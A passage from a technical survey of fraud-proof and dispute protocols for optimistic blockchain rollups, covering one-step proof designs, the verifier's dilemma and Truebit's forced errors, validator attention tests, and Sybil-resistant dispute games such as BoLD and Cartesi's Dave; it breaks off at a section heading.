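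In all three designs, the referee checks that the machine executed the compiled program correctly, but it cannot check that the program follows the rollup's rules. Base gives the example of a program that should add 1 to its input. If a faulty compiler produces instructions that add 2, Cannon will prove that they were executed correctly, even though the result is wrong. Users therefore have to trust the compiler and the client code as well as the contract.

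Ye and colleagues built a rollup, also called Specular, to avoid this. Its contract directly checks the instructions of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), in which users' contracts are already written. Validators can run any client that follows Ethereum's rules, and validators with different clients can take part in the same dispute. Ye and colleagues changed 99 lines of code in Geth and 148 in Erigon, two existing clients, so that they could produce one-step proofs.

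| Design | Instructions the referee checks | Program it proves | Trusted besides the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannon | 64-bit MIPS | *kona-client*, in Rust | Rust compiler, *kona-client* |
| WAVM | Modified WebAssembly | Part of Arbitrum's node software, in Go | Go compiler, conversion to WAVM, node software |
| Cartesi Machine | RISC-V microarchitecture | Emulator running Linux and an application | Compilers, emulator, Linux, application |
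| Specular | EVM | Users' contracts and Ethereum's transaction rules | No particular client or client compiler |

Specular also takes fewer steps, because its machine does not have to emulate the EVM with simpler instructions. Ye and colleagues executed 300 transactions from three applications in about 400,000 steps, or some 1,300 per transaction. Their verifier is about 4,000 lines of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts. Checking a step used 109,000 gas on average, compared with about 170,000 for a typical swap on the token exchange Uniswap.

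That average leaves out the cost of proving which instruction comes next. Ethereum stores a single hash of a contract's entire code, so a server has to submit all the code to prove one instruction. This raises the average to 629,000 gas. Ye and colleagues put the worst case below 3 million, a tenth of Ethereum's block gas limit at the time. This is affordable for a check that happens once per dispute.

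The EVM is poorly suited to one-step proofs because some of its instructions can hash or copy any amount of memory. Specular splits these instructions into smaller steps that each handle a fixed amount. Its contract must also reproduce Ethereum's gas charges and its rules for starting and ending transactions and blocks. The contract has to change whenever those charges or rules do, but Ethereum has historically upgraded at most twice a year. Under Optimism's and Arbitrum's designs, every change to the compiled program requires a new commitment on Ethereum, even if it only fixes a bug or makes the program faster.

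Specular therefore greatly reduces the amount of trusted code but requires a more complicated contract. The evidence for this comes from a prototype whose Erigon version lacked some functions of a working client, such as transaction fees. Erigon also began as a modified copy of Geth, so the two may share bugs.

### Blocks first, then instructions

A single claim can cover thousands of blocks. In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup assumes that Arbitrum One has four blocks a second and one claim an hour, which makes 14,400 blocks per claim. Suppose each block takes 3 billion instructions, as in the example above, and two minutes to emulate. Emulating all 14,400 would take a server 20 days, far longer than the challenge window.

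Two-level disputes avoid most of this work. The servers first compare their state commitments after whole blocks, which they already have from running the rollup normally. In this example, 14 rounds are enough to find the first block on which they disagree. They then start the emulator and narrow the dispute to a single instruction in another 32 rounds. Each server emulates one block instead of 14,400, although the total of 46 rounds is the same as for a single search over all the instructions.

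The first level concerns the result of a block and the second concerns the states of a MIPS machine, so the referee needs a link between them. In Cannon, the program recomputes the block and compares its result with the disputed claim. It exits with code 0 if the claim is right and 1 if it is wrong. The first byte of the machine's state commitment records this outcome, so a challenger cannot dispute a correct claim by submitting the final commitment of a run that confirmed it.

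Arbitrum adds a third level. Like *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, its current dispute protocol, BoLD, requires the servers to commit to the whole sequence of states before the search begins, but separately at each level. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) estimates that updating a state commitment takes several orders of magnitude more work than executing an instruction. The servers therefore first find a stretch of 2^23 instructions, about 8.4 million, and then search within it (Arbitrum, *Overview of BoLD*). For a block of 3 billion instructions, a server commits to 358 states at the ends of these stretches and 8.4 million states inside one of them, instead of 3 billion.

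Each additional level requires new claims and complicates the protocol. Nehab and colleagues propose using only one level. The search stops at a much larger step, and a validity proof settles the dispute. Servers then compute far fewer commitments, but the referee must rely on a more complicated proof system.

### When the contract and the emulator differ

An honest server runs the program in the emulator, but the referee uses the contract to check the disputed step. Suppose a bug makes the contract return 8 for an addition that gives 9 in the emulator. An attacker who knows this submits a transaction that makes the program perform the addition, then posts a claim based on 8. The honest server disputes the claim, the search ends at the addition, and the contract computes 8, so the honest server loses although it computed correctly and answered in time. If the contract instead stops with an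 error at that instruction, it returns no next state, and the honest server cannot prove its step.

The two versions need to match only in states that a correct run can reach. The last step of a dispute starts from a state that both servers accepted, and an honest server never commits to a state outside the correct run. Arbitrum therefore lets its contract handle unreachable cases in any safe way. If the contract can detect such a case, it should put the machine into an error state so that Arbitrum's governance can repair the system. If a correct run did reach a case that the contract cannot detect, a false claim could succeed.

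Coinbase's *MT64Cannon Security Review* (2025) found an error of this general kind in two MIPS instructions, SLL and SLLV. These instructions should shift a 32-bit number to the left and then extend the result to 64 bits. If the number's first bit is 1 and its other 31 bits are 0, shifting it by one place pushes the 1 off the end, so the result should be 0. Cannon's code shifted the full 64-bit register instead, which could leave ones in the upper half. Coinbase rated the problem medium severity and warned that the same instruction now had two "valid" results.

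Cartesi reduces the risk of a mismatch by generating the Solidity code automatically from the emulator's C++ code. This prevents manual translation errors, but it also copies any mistake in the C++ code into the contract. The contract also compares every memory access with a log that the server submits. According to the code's documentation, *machine solidity step*, the two versions make the same memory accesses in the same order, and a server whose log does not match loses the dispute.

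Another method is differential testing, in which developers run two implementations on the same input and compare the results. Ye and colleagues generated a one-step proof for each of the roughly 400,000 steps in their experiment and had the contract check it. The provers for Geth and Erigon produced the same proofs, apart from details such as timestamps, and all of them passed. This is good evidence for common instructions but weaker evidence for rare ones, since the transactions came from only three applications. An attacker can look for the cases that the tests missed.

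A formal proof can cover every case. Ye and colleagues left for future work a proof that their contract follows an existing mathematical specification of the EVM. For Cannon or WAVM, proving the contract correct would not be enough, because the compiler and the client program could still be wrong. Ye and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove all of this software correct.

Researchers have gone further with simpler dispute games. In *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)*, Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues (2025) study rollups that post only the hash of a batch to Ethereum and leave the batch with a committee. They designed games in which anyone can demonstrate that a posted batch is invalid or unavailable. They modelled the games in about 5,000 lines of Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks, and proved that an honest player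 can win every challenge against a dishonest one. The player can run the verified strategy directly as a program.

These games are easier to verify than a dispute in Cannon because they concern a few fixed algorithms, which Capretto and colleagues divide into large, well-defined blocks. Optimistic rollups have to handle any contract a user writes, so a proof about their disputes must also cover the interpreter that runs those contracts. As far as Capretto and colleagues knew, nobody had yet formalised the fraud proofs that optimistic rollups use for execution.

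## The Truebit game and the verifier's dilemma

A referee is useful only if someone disputes a wrong result. To find an error, a checker has to repeat the whole computation, which costs money whether or not there is an error. The verifier's dilemma is that if nobody cheats, checkers lose money and stop checking, which makes cheating profitable.

Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch, Raghav Kulkarni and Prateek Saxena described the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). The paper concerns miners, the machines that add blocks to a blockchain in return for new coins. Bitcoin's design assumed that miners were honest. According to Truebit, the company Teutsch later founded, the paper argued that they are rational and may have no incentive to verify blocks they did not create. Teutsch and Reitwießner explain that a miner verifying a long computation falls behind in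 the race for the next block, while one that skips verification may build on a block that the others reject.

In July 2015, invalid versions of the Bitcoin blockchain persisted because many miners were extending blocks without verifying them. Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, concluded that any cost of verifying is an incentive not to verify.

### The dilemma as an inspection game

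Suppose that a proposer posts a claim and a single checker decides whether to check it. Checking costs c, and catching a false claim pays R. The proposer gains G from a false claim that nobody checks and loses D if the checker catches it. In this table, the checker's payoff comes first:

| | Proposer cheats | Proposer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | R − c, −D | −c, 0 |
| Checker does not check | 0, G | 0, 0 |

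No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the proposer is always honest, the checker saves c by not checking. If the checker never checks, the proposer gains G by cheating, which makes checking worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent:

- The checker is indifferent if the expected reward equals the cost. If p is the probability of cheating, pR = c, so p = c/R.
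- The proposer is indifferent if cheating yields nothing on average. If q is the probability of checking, (1 − q)G = qD, so q = G/(G + D).

With c = $10 and R = $1,000, the proposer cheats 1% of the time. If it cheated less often, the checker would stop checking. If G = $1,000,000 and D = $1,000, the checker checks 99.9% of claims, so about one claim in 100,000 is both false and unchecked. Theft then averages about $10 per claim, the same as the cost of a check.

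Raising the reward R reduces cheating but does not increase checking, because q does not depend on R. Raising the penalty D makes the checker check less often. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) derives the same equilibrium for a more general game in which the checker also loses an amount L if it misses a false claim. The cheating probability is then c/(R + L), so a loss of $1,000 would halve it to 0.5%.

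The result assumes that the reward exceeds the cost of checking, that every check finds the error, and that the referee rules correctly at no extra cost to the checker. It also assumes that both players know the payoffs, care only about expected profit, and choose without seeing the other's choice. The players must be different people, since a proposer who is also the checker can pay the penalty to themselves. Mamageishvili and Felten note that real systems burn part of the penalty for this reason.

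*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) applies a stricter test, counting a mechanism as secure only if the intended behaviour is the unique pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises). Optimistic rollups fail this test even with one player of each kind. Their failure rate can still be low, as in the example, but a low rate is not reassuring if a single false claim can empty a rollup's bridge.

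### How Truebit supplies its own errors

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed letting Bitcoin miners challenge invalid blocks, with rewards for finding errors and penalties for false alarms. Under such a scheme, checkers earn nothing when there are no errors. In their paper on Truebit, Teutsch and Reitwießner consider it unrealistic to assume that someone honest will check for free in a large public system. Paying people to say they have checked would not help either, because they could say so without checking. Truebit instead rewards checkers for finding errors and ensures that some errors occur.

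A task proceeds as follows:

1. The task giver posts a program, deadlines, a reward for the solution and a tax that goes into a jackpot fund.
2. Would-be solvers bid for the task. Each has locked a bond and posted the hash of a secret random string. The miner of the next block in effect picks one of them.
3. The solver runs the program and commits to two hashes, one of the correct answer and one of a wrong answer.
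4. The hash of the next block becomes known. The solver hashes it together with the secret string, and if the result is below a threshold, the solver must put forward the wrong answer. This is a forced error. Otherwise, it puts forward the correct one.
5. Checkers, who have also locked bonds, run the program themselves. To challenge the answer, a checker posts the hash of an even number. Posting the hash of an odd number means no challenge and disguises the real ones.
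6. After the deadline, the checkers reveal their numbers. If there is no challenge, the solver reveals its secret string to prove that no error was forced, and collects the reward.
7. If there is a challenge, the solver also reveals the string. After a forced error, the solver hands over its second answer and the challengers share a jackpot. If the error was not forced, the solver and the challenger play the verification game.

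The verification game uses the search by Canetti and colleagues, with the computation split into several parts per round, but only the solver posts state commitments, and the challenger names the first one it disputes. The contract acts as what the paper calls the "judge" and executes the one step left in dispute. If the solver loses, it forfeits its bond and the task giver gets a refund. If the challenger loses, it forfeits its bond, and half of it goes to the solver.

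The two sources of randomness keep the forced error secret. The task giver cannot design a task that will have a forced error, because the block hash does not exist yet. The solver must commit to its answers before that hash appears, so it cannot accept only tasks with forced errors. The checkers do not know the solver's string until after they decide whether to challenge.

Teutsch and Reitwießner set the rate of forced errors at one task in a thousand. A checker that spends $10 on every task spends $10,000 per forced error on average, and profits if its share of the jackpot exceeds that amount. In the inspection game, checking pays only if the proposer cheats with a probability above c/R. Truebit makes R large enough for the forced error rate of 1/1,000 to exceed c/R, so checking pays even if every solver is honest. Mamageishvili and Felten likewise find that constant checking is stable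 if the protocol's designer posts enough wrong claims.

A philanthropist makes the first deposit into the jackpot fund, and the tax funds the jackpots after that. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate the tax at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, and limit a jackpot to a third of the fund. The payout is proportional to the difficulty of the task, so that checkers do not pick only easy tasks. A bond must exceed the expected jackpot payout per task plus the cost of a verification game.

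### Splitting the jackpot

If challengers shared a fixed jackpot equally, one of them could take most of it by challenging under many names. Truebit therefore halves the total for each additional challenger, so that k challengers share J/2^(k−1). For a jackpot J of $100,000:

| Challengers | Total paid | Share of each | Average per task checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
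| 2 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25 |
| 3 | $25,000 | $8,333 | $8.33 |
| 4 | $12,500 | $3,125 | $3.13 |

If there is one other challenger, a checker receives $25,000 with one identity, but only $16,667 with two (two shares of $8,333). Teutsch and Reitwießner show that halving is the smallest reduction that makes false identities unprofitable however many others take part. In their summary of the protocol, each challenger receives J/2^(k−1), but their security argument holds only if that is the total paid to all challengers. If each challenger received that amount, a checker would receive the same with two identities as with one.

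The rule also makes honest checkers expensive to attract. The solver knows about a forced error without checking, and Teutsch and Reitwießner expect it to challenge its own answer. An independent checker must therefore share the jackpot with at least the solver, and gets at most a quarter of J. If checking costs $10, a jackpot of $100,000 supports only one independent checker, who earns $25 per task on average. With two, each would earn $8.33, which is less than the cost of checking.

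Yet their estimate of Truebit's security assumes that the tax supports at least six checkers per task. With six checkers and the solver, each challenger receives J/448, so J must exceed $4.48 million. Because of the one-third limit, the fund must hold more than $13 million to secure tasks that cost $10 to check. The requirement is lower if the number of checkers varies from task to task, since some checkers then share J with fewer others, but J must still exceed a million dollars. The tax could cover the average payout, which is well below J, but it would be difficult to build up the fund and keep it full.

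An attacker can also shrink the payouts deliberately to drive other checkers away. It checks tasks honestly until it finds a forced error, then challenges under five names. The solver and one honest checker also challenge, which brings the total to seven and cuts the honest checker's share from $25,000 to $223. The attacker loses no bonds, because its challenges are correct. Once the other checkers have given up, it can submit a false answer to a task of its own.

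Teutsch and Reitwießner reply that honest checkers should choose tasks at random. If the attacker holds at most a sixth of the checkers' bonds, each task has five honest checkers on average, and the chance that none of them checks a false answer is below e^−5, or 0.7%. This holds if the honest checkers stay. But the paper also assumes that people check only while they expect a profit, and the attack removes that profit. Choosing at random makes it harder to predict which tasks go unchecked, but it does not restore the lost income.

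The defence against collusion is stronger. A group of solvers could submit wrong answers to every task and wait for a forced error, but it would lose money, because it would forfeit a bond nearly every time and each bond exceeds the average jackpot payout per task. Checkers who challenge every answer without checking it lose money for the same reason.

A solver can also announce its secret string early to show that there is no forced error, so that nobody checks its false answer. After Zack Lawrence pointed this out, Teutsch and Reitwießner added a rule that anyone who reports the string receives half the solver's bond. The protocol burns the other half and selects a new solver. This rule works against public announcements, but a solver could in principle use a validity proof to show that no error was forced while keeping the string secret.

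### What became of Truebit

Truebit now sells Truebit Verify, a subscription service that issues attestations for program runs, requests to outside data sources and blockchain transactions. Operators of the machines that do the work must lock up the project's token, TRU, and receive their rewards in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency. The Ethereum version is still available, but the company encourages users of that version to move to the new service.

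The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reports that on 8 January 2026 an attack on a Truebit contract took 8,535 ether, worth $26.6 million. The security firm Halborn traced the theft to a five-year-old contract that sold TRU tokens. An arithmetic flaw set the price of an extremely large order close to zero, so the attacker could buy tokens and sell them back for ether. The contract's source code was not public. The theft did not involve forced errors or the verification game, so it is not evidence against either, but it shows that a sound dispute procedure cannot protect money held in other contracts.

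### Testing whether validators pay attention

Adding more validators does not solve the dilemma, because each relies on the others. Mamageishvili and Felten calculate this for a rollup that holds $1 billion, with a proposer's bond of $1 million and a cost of $1 per check. In equilibrium, a single validator checks 99.9% of claims. With twelve validators, each checks 44%, and the chance that nobody checks a claim is still 0.1%. But each expects a smaller share of the reward, so the proposer can cheat more often before checking becomes worthwhile. The probability of a false claim rises from 0.9 to 5.3 in a million. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend as few validators as possible, though more than one in case some go offline.

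They also propose paying validators for checking correct claims. The proposer initially withholds its result and publishes a random challenge. Each validator hashes its own result together with a secret it shares with the proposer, and must post a short message if the hash is below a threshold. A validator that has not done the computation cannot tell whether it should post. If it chooses wrongly, the proposer can prove the error and collect half of the validator's fine.

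Let P be the probability that a validator has to post. Posting pays m and costs b, and failing to post when required costs L. Checking is worthwhile if P(m − b + L) > c, where c is the cost of checking. With c = $10, m − b = $100 and L = $900, P must exceed 1%. At 1%, though, the validator earns only $1 per claim for $10 of work and would do better to leave. To cover its costs, P must exceed 10%, or more if its bond could earn a return elsewhere. The threat of a fine can make registered validators check claims, but the rollup still has to pay the full cost of checking to keep them.

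*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a simpler test. After a proposer posts a state commitment, the contract occasionally picks one validator at random. Before a deadline, the validator must submit the two hashes directly below the root of the state tree, and the contract checks that they produce the root. A validator that does not answer pays a fine. If its answer does not match, a dispute begins.

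With N validators, a test probability t per claim and a fine F, each validator expects to lose tF/N per claim by being inattentive. Constant checking is an equilibrium if this loss is at least c, the cost of checking a claim. Lee puts the cost of running a validator at $600 a month, or 13.9 cents per claim if there is a claim every ten minutes. For ten validators and a fine of $498, testing 0.28% of claims is enough. That is about 0.4 tests a day, or one per validator every 25 days. Lee instead gives an interval of 74.7 days, which corresponds to a monthly cost of $200 rather than $600.

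A test takes little work, since the validator submits two hashes and the contract computes one more. But the correct response is the same for every validator, so a lazy one could copy it from any machine that has the current state. Lee also acknowledges that passing the test does not show that a validator could complete a fraud proof. In 2024, a validator on the rollup Kroma had a misconfigured virtual machine, a problem this test would not reveal.

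*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana, Bala and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which checkers, called watchtowers, must give evidence that they did the computation. Each watchtower computes a Merkle root over all the intermediate states of a batch, a root the proposer does not publish. It feeds this root and the final state commitment into a verifiable random function, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but whose output others can check. If the output is below a threshold, the watchtower posts it and claims a bounty. Other watchtowers check the output against their own Merkle root and can challenge it. The loser of a challenge forfeits its bond.

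The bounty must exceed the cost of checking divided by the chance of winning. If a check costs $10 and a watchtower wins 1% of the time, the bounty must be more than $1,000. Sheng and colleagues prove that under these conditions, working is each watchtower's best choice whatever the others do. The proof assumes that the watchtowers act separately. If they all sign a contract to use the same invented root, and the fine for breaking it is large enough, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody works and all of them earn more. To counter this, Sheng and colleagues propose paying secret informers. A single watchtower outside the contract would also defeat it by challenging the invented root.

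They deployed the system on an Ethereum test network, where ten operators on three continents watched the rollups Optimism and Base. Their checks could confirm batches in about three minutes, while a state commitment took 45 minutes to appear on Ethereum. The deployment shows that the software is practical, but it is weaker evidence about incentives because rollups on a test network hold nothing worth stealing.

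### Validators with their own money at stake

Sheng and colleagues complain that deployed rollups have no such incentives and rely on the informal argument that people with money in a system will check it to protect that money. Teutsch and Reitwießner accept this argument for valuable tasks, which they expect the parties concerned to check regardless of the jackpot's size. They do not accept it in general, because people may later rely on a result that was computed before they had any interest in it.

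Suppose that one claim in 10,000 is false and that an exchange would lose the million dollars it has on the rollup if a false claim succeeded. Without checking, the exchange loses an average of $100 per claim, so a $10 check is worthwhile. If the same million belongs to 10,000 users with $100 each, each user loses an average of one cent per claim, so none of them pays $10 to check.

Free-riding can also defeat the argument when every stake is large. Suppose ten exchanges each have a million dollars at stake. If one is sure to check, the others gain nothing by checking too. If they decide independently and with the same probability, each is indifferent between checking and not checking when there is a 10% chance that none of the other nine will check. There is then a 7.7% chance that nobody checks. With two exchanges, that chance is 1%, and a single exchange would always check. Mamageishvili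 and Felten find a similar effect among validators. If one has a bond at stake, another without a bond never checks in equilibrium.

The argument is strongest for businesses that have to execute the chain anyway, such as liquidity providers that pay out withdrawals early. Lee estimates that a suitable machine costs $220 to $520 a month, depending on the rollup, which is small for a business with millions at stake. Checking adds almost nothing to that cost, so such a business has little to gain by relying on others to check. It still has to compare its result with the proposer's claim and be ready to lock a bond and pursue a dispute to the end.

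## Disputes with many participants

A validator that finds a false claim may face more than one opponent. Rollups are meant to let anyone post and dispute results, but a contract on Ethereum cannot distinguish a hundred people from one person with a hundred accounts. An attack that uses many identities in this way is called a Sybil attack. When Delphi Digital's *a look at dispute resolution protocols in optimistic rollups* appeared, the dispute systems in operation avoided the problem by admitting only entities with a known reputation, which could be punished or expelled. Users then depend on at least one of those entities to act for them.

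### One honest validator and a hundred false claims

Suppose an attacker posts 100 different false claims, with a bond for each, against one correct claim. An honest validator can win every match by bisection. To prevent stalling, the contract gives each side a clock, as in chess, which runs only while that side has to move. Nehab and colleagues describe clocks of about a week, long enough to protect an honest validator whose transactions the attacker keeps off Ethereum. But an attacker can make a match last about a week by letting its own clock run out, even if the honest validator always moves at once.

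If the matches take place one after another, 100 false claims delay the correct result and all withdrawals that depend on it by about 100 weeks. The attacker loses one bond a week, so with a bond of 1 ether, a year's delay costs it 52 ether. It can continue for as long as it can pay.

If all 100 matches run in parallel, they finish in about a week, but the honest validator has to conduct them all at once. Nehab and colleagues estimate that a match takes up to 0.05 ether in gas, so 100 matches cost up to 5 ether and a million cost up to 50,000. The validator also needs enough computing power to respond in every match. If it runs out of ether or computing power, it misses a deadline and the contract may accept a false claim. Nehab and colleagues therefore argue that assuming one honest participant is not enough without also considering that participant's resources.

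*Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* (2024) proves composable security, but this alone does not limit how long a Sybil attack lasts or how much it costs the honest side.

A knockout tournament would seem to limit both, because most of the false claims would eliminate each other, but as explained earlier, a dishonest validator can post the correct answer and then lose on purpose. With 101 claims there are seven rounds, so the honest validator plays at most seven matches. To deal with deliberate losses, *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* considers putting everyone who posts the same final state into one team. However, team members may disagree about the states in between, so any bisection can start a new dispute inside the team. In the worst case, the honest validator has to prove every step of the computation, which is no better than having the contract run the program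 itself.

### Committing to the whole history

The solution, mentioned earlier, is to make each claim a Merkle root over the state commitments after every step, known as a history commitment. For a computation of eight steps with state commitments s1 to s8, the tree is:

```
                     c18
            c14               c58
        c12     c34       c56     c78
       s1  s2  s3  s4    s5  s6  s7  s8
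```

Suppose that A, who is honest, and D, who is dishonest, have both posted the claim c18. When someone disputes it, the contract requires the two hashes below c18. It hashes the pair together and compares the result with c18. Barring a hash collision, only c14 and c58 pass this check. If D sends anything else, or nothing, A can still send the right pair before the deadline. The same check applies at each level down to the leaves, and the contract itself verifies the last step. D therefore cannot deliberately lose the dispute while A is active.

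D could also post the correct final state s8 with false states before it. That history has a different root, so the contract treats it as a separate claim, and D can repeatedly lose disputes over it without affecting c18. A commitment to s8 alone would not distinguish the two claims, so D's false account of the middle of the run would count against everyone who had posted s8.

The contract checks every message against the claim, so it does not matter who sends it. One honest validator can start a defence and another can finish it, even if they have never communicated and do not trust each other.

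This protection requires a lot of hashing. In a test for *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, a program of about 10 billion instructions took 109 seconds to run, and 250 seconds when the machine also computed a state commitment every 2^24 instructions (about 17 million). The search needs the several levels described earlier because these commitments are sparse.

### BoLD: all claims in one dispute

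In Arbitrum's protocol, all the claims compete at once. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, describe three kinds of move:

1. *Posting a claim.* A validator posts a history commitment for the whole computation, with a bond.
2. *Bisection.* Two claims are rivals if they agree on the history up to some step and disagree about the same stretch after it. If a claim has a rival, anyone can split it into two claims, one for each half of the stretch. The contract checks that the two halves hash to the original commitment.
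3. *One-step proof.* Once a disputed claim covers a single step, anyone can prove it.

If two rivals have identical first halves, the contract stores that half once, and the dispute continues in the second half. Otherwise it continues in the first half.

BoLD uses a timer for each claim instead of chess clocks. The timer runs while the claim has no rival. A claim's total is the time on its own timer plus the smaller of its two halves' totals, and a one-step proof counts as infinite time. The contract accepts an original claim once its total reaches a threshold T.

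Let T be seven days and the computation eight steps long. An honest validator posts the correct claim on day 0. On day 1, an attacker posts a claim that is false from step 6 onwards. The dispute then goes as follows:

- *Day 1.* The correct claim has one day on its timer, which now stops. The honest validator at once splits the claim into steps 1–4 and steps 5–8. Neither half has a rival, so both timers run.
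- *Day 4.* The attacker splits its own claim. Its first half is identical to the honest one, but its second half is a rival, so the honest timer for steps 5–8 stops at three days. The honest validator splits that claim too, and the timers of the two new halves start.
- *Day 7.* The attacker has not moved again. The new halves have three days each, so the total for steps 5–8 is 3 + 3 = 6. The total for steps 1–4 is also 6. The original claim therefore has 1 + 6 = 7 days, and the contract accepts it.

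The time the attacker spends waiting counts towards the correct claim but not the false one, because the attacker's version of steps 5–8 had a rival from the start and its timer never ran. If the attacker keeps moving instead, the dispute soon reaches step 6, where only the honest side can produce a valid one-step proof.

Alvarez and colleagues prove that a dispute ends within 2T, however many false claims there are. The threshold T must cover the time needed for all the moves plus the longest time an attacker can keep honest transactions off Ethereum. If the attacker blocks no transactions, the dispute takes about T. The proof assumes a collision-resistant hash function, a limit on that blocking, and honest participants who can pay for every move they need. Arbitrum has used BoLD on its main chain since February 2025.

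The honest side's work grows in proportion to the number of false claims. For N false claims about 2^k steps, it needs at most Nk bisections, N one-step proofs and N(k + 1) transactions to update the timers. For 100 false claims and 2^30 steps, the limits are 3,000 bisections, 100 proofs and 3,100 updates. The actual work is usually less, because the honest side bisects its original claim only once, however many rivals it has. Alvarez and colleagues also prove that, apart from that first bisection, the honest side never has to bisect or prove more claims than the attacker bisects, so an attacker cannot create much work just by posting claims and leaving them.

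In the single-level version, one honest bond is enough against any number of false claims. With Arbitrum's three levels, one is no longer enough, because each new level requires new claims with new bonds. With L levels and N false claims in each dispute, the honest side's work can grow as N^L and its bonds as N^(L−1). The attacker's bonds grow as N^L, so the attacker still has to lock up more than the honest side.

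### Optimism's tree of attacks and defences

Optimism's dispute game lets strangers cooperate without history commitments. Each claim gives the machine's state after a particular step, and each move adds a claim in reply to an earlier one, so the claims form a tree. A validator that disagrees with a claim attacks it by posting its own state for an earlier step. If it agrees with the state but still wants to contest the result, it "defends" the claim by posting a state for a later step. In both cases, the new step is in the middle of the range still in dispute.

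The 16-step computation used earlier, in which A is honest and B makes an error at step 11, gives this sequence:

| Move | Validator | Reply to the previous claim | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | None (original claim) | State after step 16 |
| 2 | A | Attack | State after step 8 |
| 3 | B | Defence | State after step 12 |
| 4 | A | Attack | State after step 10 |
| 5 | B | Defence | State after step 11 |
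| 6 | A | One-step proof | Execution of step 11 |

When time runs out, the contract works back from the last move. A claim falls if any reply to it stands, and otherwise it stands. A's proof defeats B's claim about step 11, so A's claim about step 10 stands and B's claim about step 12 falls. A's claim about step 8 therefore stands, and the original claim falls.

Suppose D also attacks the original claim but posts a false state for step 8 and lets B refute it. A's attack is a separate branch of the tree, and one successful attack is enough to defeat the original claim. If the original claim is correct, the honest validators have to answer every attack on it. D may answer one badly, but A can add a better answer to the same attack. The referee therefore never has to decide which validator represents the honest side.

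State commitments are much easier to compute than history commitments, but every move requires a bond, and the honest side has to oppose every false claim and reply in parallel. According to Nehab and colleagues, the honest side needs at least 51% of the amount the attacker is prepared to lose. When Optimism released the protocol, Alvarez and colleagues knew of no analysis that established its security, so there was no proved bound to compare with BoLD's.

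### Cartesi's tournaments

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* keeps the knockout format but pairs history commitments instead of people. Everyone who posts the same commitment belongs to one team, and any member can act for it. In a match, the contract follows the two Merkle trees down to the first leaf where they differ and checks the corresponding step. A team that misses a deadline is eliminated. With p different claims, the honest team plays at most ⌈log₂ p⌉ matches, so doubling the number of false claims adds at most one match.

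Diego Nehab and Augusto Teixeira, who designed the tournament, tested it with a program that calculated the electricity bills of 100 households under Linux. One honest participant faced 300 others programmed to cheat, some by altering a household's data and others by altering the final result. The honest participant won a four-level tournament in 128 minutes. All the participants ran on one 48-core computer, so the test is good evidence that the computing load is manageable, but none of the opponents stalled for days.

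Stalling is the main weakness of the design. The paper has no model of timing, so Alvarez and colleagues assumed the chess clocks of Arbitrum's earlier protocol. With eight false claims and one correct claim, the tournament has four rounds and takes four weeks, or five if the attacker also blocks honest transactions, compared with one or two weeks for BoLD. If the tournament has several levels, each match contains a whole tournament on the level below, so the rounds multiply. Eight false claims on two levels take 4 × 4 = 16 weeks, and four false claims on three levels take 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weeks. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need fewer than 80 bonds for either attack. They saw no obvious way to make the design practical, since a single level required too much hashing and several levels took too long.

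Dave, Cartesi's answer to this problem, searches on a single level and has much shorter rounds. With the settings that Nehab and colleagues recommend, each side can stall for eight hours per match, and a round lasts 18 hours, including the time for moves. An attacker can block an honest validator for eight hours, so the contract counts each claim's lost rounds instead of eliminating it after one missed deadline. Nehab and colleagues assume that an attacker can block transactions for at most a week in total, which is 21 periods of eight hours, so a claim is eliminated after 21 losses.

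After each round, the contract sorts the remaining claims by their losses and groups neighbours together. In this example, claims play in pairs and are out after three losses. A is the correct claim, and B, C and D are false:

| Round | Matches | Losses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A beats B, C beats D | A 0, B 1, C 0, D 1 |
| 2 | A beats C, B beats D | A 0, B 1, C 1, D 2 |
| 3 | A beats B, C beats D | A 0, B 2, C 1, D out |
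| 4 | A beats C, B has no opponent | A 0, B 2, C 2 |
| 5 | A beats B, C has no opponent | A 0, B out, C 2 |
| 6 | A beats C | A 0, C out |

The sorting matters because the attacker decides the results between its own claims. If it could also choose the pairs, it would let half its claims lose to the other half until they were eliminated. The survivors would have no losses, and the attacker could then sacrifice half of the survivors in the same way. Nehab and colleagues show that the delay would then be no shorter than in the earlier tournament.

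They prove that a dispute among N claims, with groups of up to G claims and elimination after K losses, takes fewer than

13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N)

rounds. Their recommended settings are K = 21 and G = 4. For about a million claims (2^20), the formula gives 312 rounds, or 234 days. The delay they report for this case is much shorter, at 47 rounds or about 35 days, and 50 days if the attacker also uses its full week of blocking. These shorter figures assume a particular strategy for the attacker. A computer search through all possible strategies in smaller disputes, with up to 4,096 claims and elimination after 9 to 12 losses, found none that lasted longer. This is strong evidence for the shorter figures, but Nehab and colleagues have not proved them.

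Dave costs the honest side little. In a group of four, the correct claim has three matches per round, so 47 rounds cost about 7 ether in gas at 0.05 ether per match. The validator also needs enough computing power for three matches at once, including a validity proof in each. A commenter on *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a post about the design on an Ethereum research forum, could not find the assumptions behind the cost and duration of a match, such as the number of bisections, in the paper. Dave is slow against a single stubborn opponent, whose false claim can last 21 rounds, or almost 16 days, while a match in the earlier tournament takes about a week.

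### Time or resources

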